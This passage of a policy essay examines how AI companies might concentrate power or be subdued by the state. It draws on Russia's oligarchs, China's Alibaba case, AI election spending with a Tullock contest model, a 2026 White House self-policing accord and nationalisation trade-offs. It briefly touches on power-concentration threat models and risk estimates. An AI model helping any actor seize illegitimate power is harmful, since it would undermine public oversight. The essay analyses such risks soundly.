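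Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot about how AI could concentrate power, but Emil Michael, a senior defence official, welcomed the appeal ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". He has a point, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But voters may never hear about secret surveillance, so elections are a weak check on it. Both worries would be smaller if Congress decided which military and domestic uses of AI to allow, because the permitted uses would then depend less on which company held the contract.

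### Russia's magnates, 1996 to 2003

Rival businessmen in 1990s Russia were powerful only when they worked together. In late 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and gave them shares in state companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the bankers arranged sales at which they or their allies bought the shares cheaply. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's group paid about $310 million for 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos, which was worth around $30 billion by 2003.

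Many of these sales were due to take place after the presidential election of June 1996. President Boris Yeltsin had single-digit support early that year, and his Communist opponent was likely to reverse the deals. Several rival bankers, including Boris Berezovsky and Vladimir Gusinsky, agreed to fund Yeltsin's campaign together. Gusinsky owned the largest private television channel and Berezovsky had great influence over the main state channel, and both channels supported the president. Yeltsin won the second round by 54 per cent to 40.

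The alliance lasted about a year, and the rivalry that followed made the struggle for influence fiercer. In July 1997 a group led by another of the bankers, Vladimir Potanin, outbid a group linked to Gusinsky for a quarter of the state telephone company. Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their media to attack the ministers who had run the auction, which contributed to Anatoly Chubais losing his post as finance minister that November.

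Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, dealt with the magnates one at a time. Prosecutors jailed Gusinsky that June, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the authorities had used his detention to make him sell his media company. The state gas company took control of Gusinsky's television channel in 2001. Berezovsky had helped Putin win, but he went into exile in late 2000 and sold his television shares to Roman Abramovich, a former partner. Putin let most of the others keep their property on the widely understood condition that they stay out of politics.

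Khodorkovsky, by then Russia's richest man, kept funding opposition parties and lobbying against oil taxes. Security officers arrested him on 25 October 2003. His fellow magnates protested cautiously at first and then did nothing effective. Abramovich, whose oil company had just agreed to merge with Yukos, withdrew from the merger after the arrest and sold his company to the state gas company for $13 billion in 2005. By then the state had sold Yukos's largest oil producer to an unknown firm, and the state oil company Rosneft had bought that firm within days.

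The magnates might have lost even if they had stayed united, because Putin controlled the prosecutors and the security services, and most Russians disliked the magnates. But their divisions let him remove them one at a time and gave some of them a reason to help him. Ordinary Russians gained little protection whether the magnates were powerful or defeated. In 1996 the magnates used their television channels to protect their own deals, and after 2003 the president had hardly any opponents with money or a national broadcaster.

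### Alibaba and Ant after 2020

In December 2020, a month after halting Ant Group's share sale, China's government opened a competition case against Alibaba, the online shopping company that Jack Ma had also founded. Alibaba had been making merchants choose between selling on its websites and on a competitor's. In April 2021 the regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, or 4 per cent of its Chinese sales in 2019. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6.

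Alibaba had strong competitors throughout, but they had no reason to defend it, and some of them gained. JD.com, another shopping company, had sued Alibaba over the same practice and won 1 billion yuan in damages in 2023. Merchants also benefited because they could sell through more than one company. In this respect the Chinese case went better for customers than the Russian one.

The government also fined the delivery company Meituan and the taxi company Didi, and ordered Tencent, Alibaba's largest competitor, to let users of its messaging service open links to Alibaba's shops. Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to social projects that the government favoured. The companies continued to compete, but none of them could use that competition to resist the state.

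American companies have protections that Khodorkovsky and Ma lacked. Anthropic criticised the government in public, won a case in one court, lost in another and sold shares to investors two months later. The Russian and Chinese cases show that when courts don't restrain a government, it can subdue competing companies, and they can do little to restrain it.

### Spending on elections

Companies also try to influence who governs. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

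The two camps opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future had named the main sponsor of New York's AI safety bill as its first target. In The Star, Mukunda calls the contest "in some ways" a proxy war, in which OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic or their executives supported different candidates. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on it, roughly what Anthropic earns in four hours. A winning candidate for the House of Representatives typically spends about $3 million.

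The winner, whom former mayor Michael Bloomberg had endorsed, had co-sponsored the same safety bill. Mukunda regards the result as a draw, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. Fear of such spending could influence how legislators vote even if the industry's candidates often lose. But politicians have also learned that an AI company may help fund the other side.

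### Does rivalry make the contest for power fiercer?

Mukunda thinks the valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly. If none does, he argues, they will compete for power with one another as well as with the state, which could intensify the struggle. This argument about rivalry doesn't depend on his claim about valuations, which is doubtful because investors valued both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion in November, and several companies can earn large profits in one industry, as they do in cloud computing.

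The economist Luigi Zingales argued the opposite about American banks in 2012. While the law kept commercial banks, investment banks and insurers apart, they wanted different things from Congress and their lobbying partly cancelled out. After Congress let them combine, the largest firms wanted the same things and became harder to resist.

Both can be right, depending on what the companies are lobbying for. In economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the money spent. In an invented example, a safety law would cost the AI industry $900 million, and its supporters spend $100 million campaigning for it. A single company would spend $200 million to stop the law, because each dollar beyond that would save it less than a dollar on average. It would succeed two times in three. If four equal companies shared the cost of the law, each would have only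 $225 million at stake and would hope that the others paid for the campaign. Together they would spend $50 million and succeed one time in three.

Competition increases spending on influence when only one company can win a government contract. Two companies competing for a contract that would bring $900 million of profit would spend a total of $450 million on influence, whereas a single company would have no rival to outspend.

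| Companies | Joint spending against a law that all dislike | Chance of stopping the law | Joint spending to win one contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | 67% | $0 |
| 2 | $112 million | 53% | $450 million |
| 4 | $50 million | 33% | $675 million |

So rivalry weakens the companies when they share an interest, but makes them spend more when they want something only one of them can have. Mukunda's claim fits the competition for defence contracts, government favour and exemptions. Zingales's claim fits the fight over safety laws, unless the companies organise. A joint committee such as Leading the Future exists partly to share the cost among donors.

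Companies may also take opposite sides on a law. Anthropic endorsed a California AI safety bill in September 2025 while industry groups opposed it, and the governor signed it that month. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so the endorsement may have mattered less than the milder terms. But legislators who support regulation can more easily answer warnings that a law would destroy the industry when a leading company says it can comply.

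### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeal ruling against Anthropic, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

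In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. In his view, it turns the self-regulation the companies were hoping for into state policy. An external auditor could still find problems that a company had missed, but the public would learn of them only if the company or the auditor chose to publish them.

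Competition does little to correct an arrangement that suits every competitor. If only one company had obtained weak supervision, the others would have complained. But all six had a reason to prefer these terms to a law with penalties, at least in the short run, although Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for binding rules that month. The fact that all six signed is also a sign of the government's influence. Anthropic signed while the same administration was excluding it from defence work, and a company in that position has much to gain from staying on good terms with the president.

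In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how an alliance of this kind could go much further. Elections would continue, and voters would choose the candidate who offered them the most material benefits, but a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe. People might accept this because they were getting richer. Several companies could take part and still compete for customers, much as Russia's bankers remained rivals while they financed Yeltsin.

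The accord is very different from that scenario. It is public, it gives the companies no new legal powers, and Congress could replace it with a law. The scenario is still useful because nobody in it seizes power by force, so a watchdog looking only for coups would miss it.

### What nationalisation would change

A government that distrusted the companies could take them over. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways under a wartime law. The owners kept their property and received rent, and the government returned the railways in March 1920. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to seize them. A president who wanted to nationalise an AI company would therefore probably need Congress's approval.

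The constitution also requires fair compensation. At their November valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $2.75 trillion, or roughly half of annual federal revenue. The purchase would not include the data centres they rent, and Google's AI laboratory is part of a much larger company. The government could pay less if the shares fell first. Its own threats could make them fall, although the owners would then argue in court for the earlier price.

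Public ownership would remove some dangers. Private shareholders would no longer appoint the people in charge or collect the profits, and Congress could set the budget and question the managers under oath. The companies would stop financing election campaigns, and their managers would not have to weigh safety against sales.

Nationalisation would also remove the separation from government that allowed Anthropic to refuse. The managers of a nationalised company would work for the president, who could dismiss them, and they could hardly have sued the Department of Defense. Its staff could not legally strike, because federal law forbids government employees to do so. They could resign, but they would have no competitor to join if the state had taken over every leading company. The Crown's takeover of the East India Company is a discouraging precedent, because it gave the people of India no vote.

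The Forethought estimates give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose nationalising every leading American company removed all the risk from routes led by a company's head, which is 8 percentage points. The overall risk would still rise if the risk from the other routes, about 15 points, grew by more than about half. An increase of that size is conceivable, because a president who already controlled the companies would not need to persuade one to help. If Cotra is right to fear that a company could outgrow its government, the 8 points are too low and nationalisation looks better.

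The government can also gain control without buying a whole company. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in return for grants it had mostly promised already. It agreed not to take a seat on the board and, with some exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. The Defense Production Act might give the government more control than such a stake. No court has decided whether the government could use the act to force a company to retrain a model so that it stopped refusing certain requests. If a court allowed this, the company would keep its owners and profits but could not refuse such an order, and customers might not notice the change.
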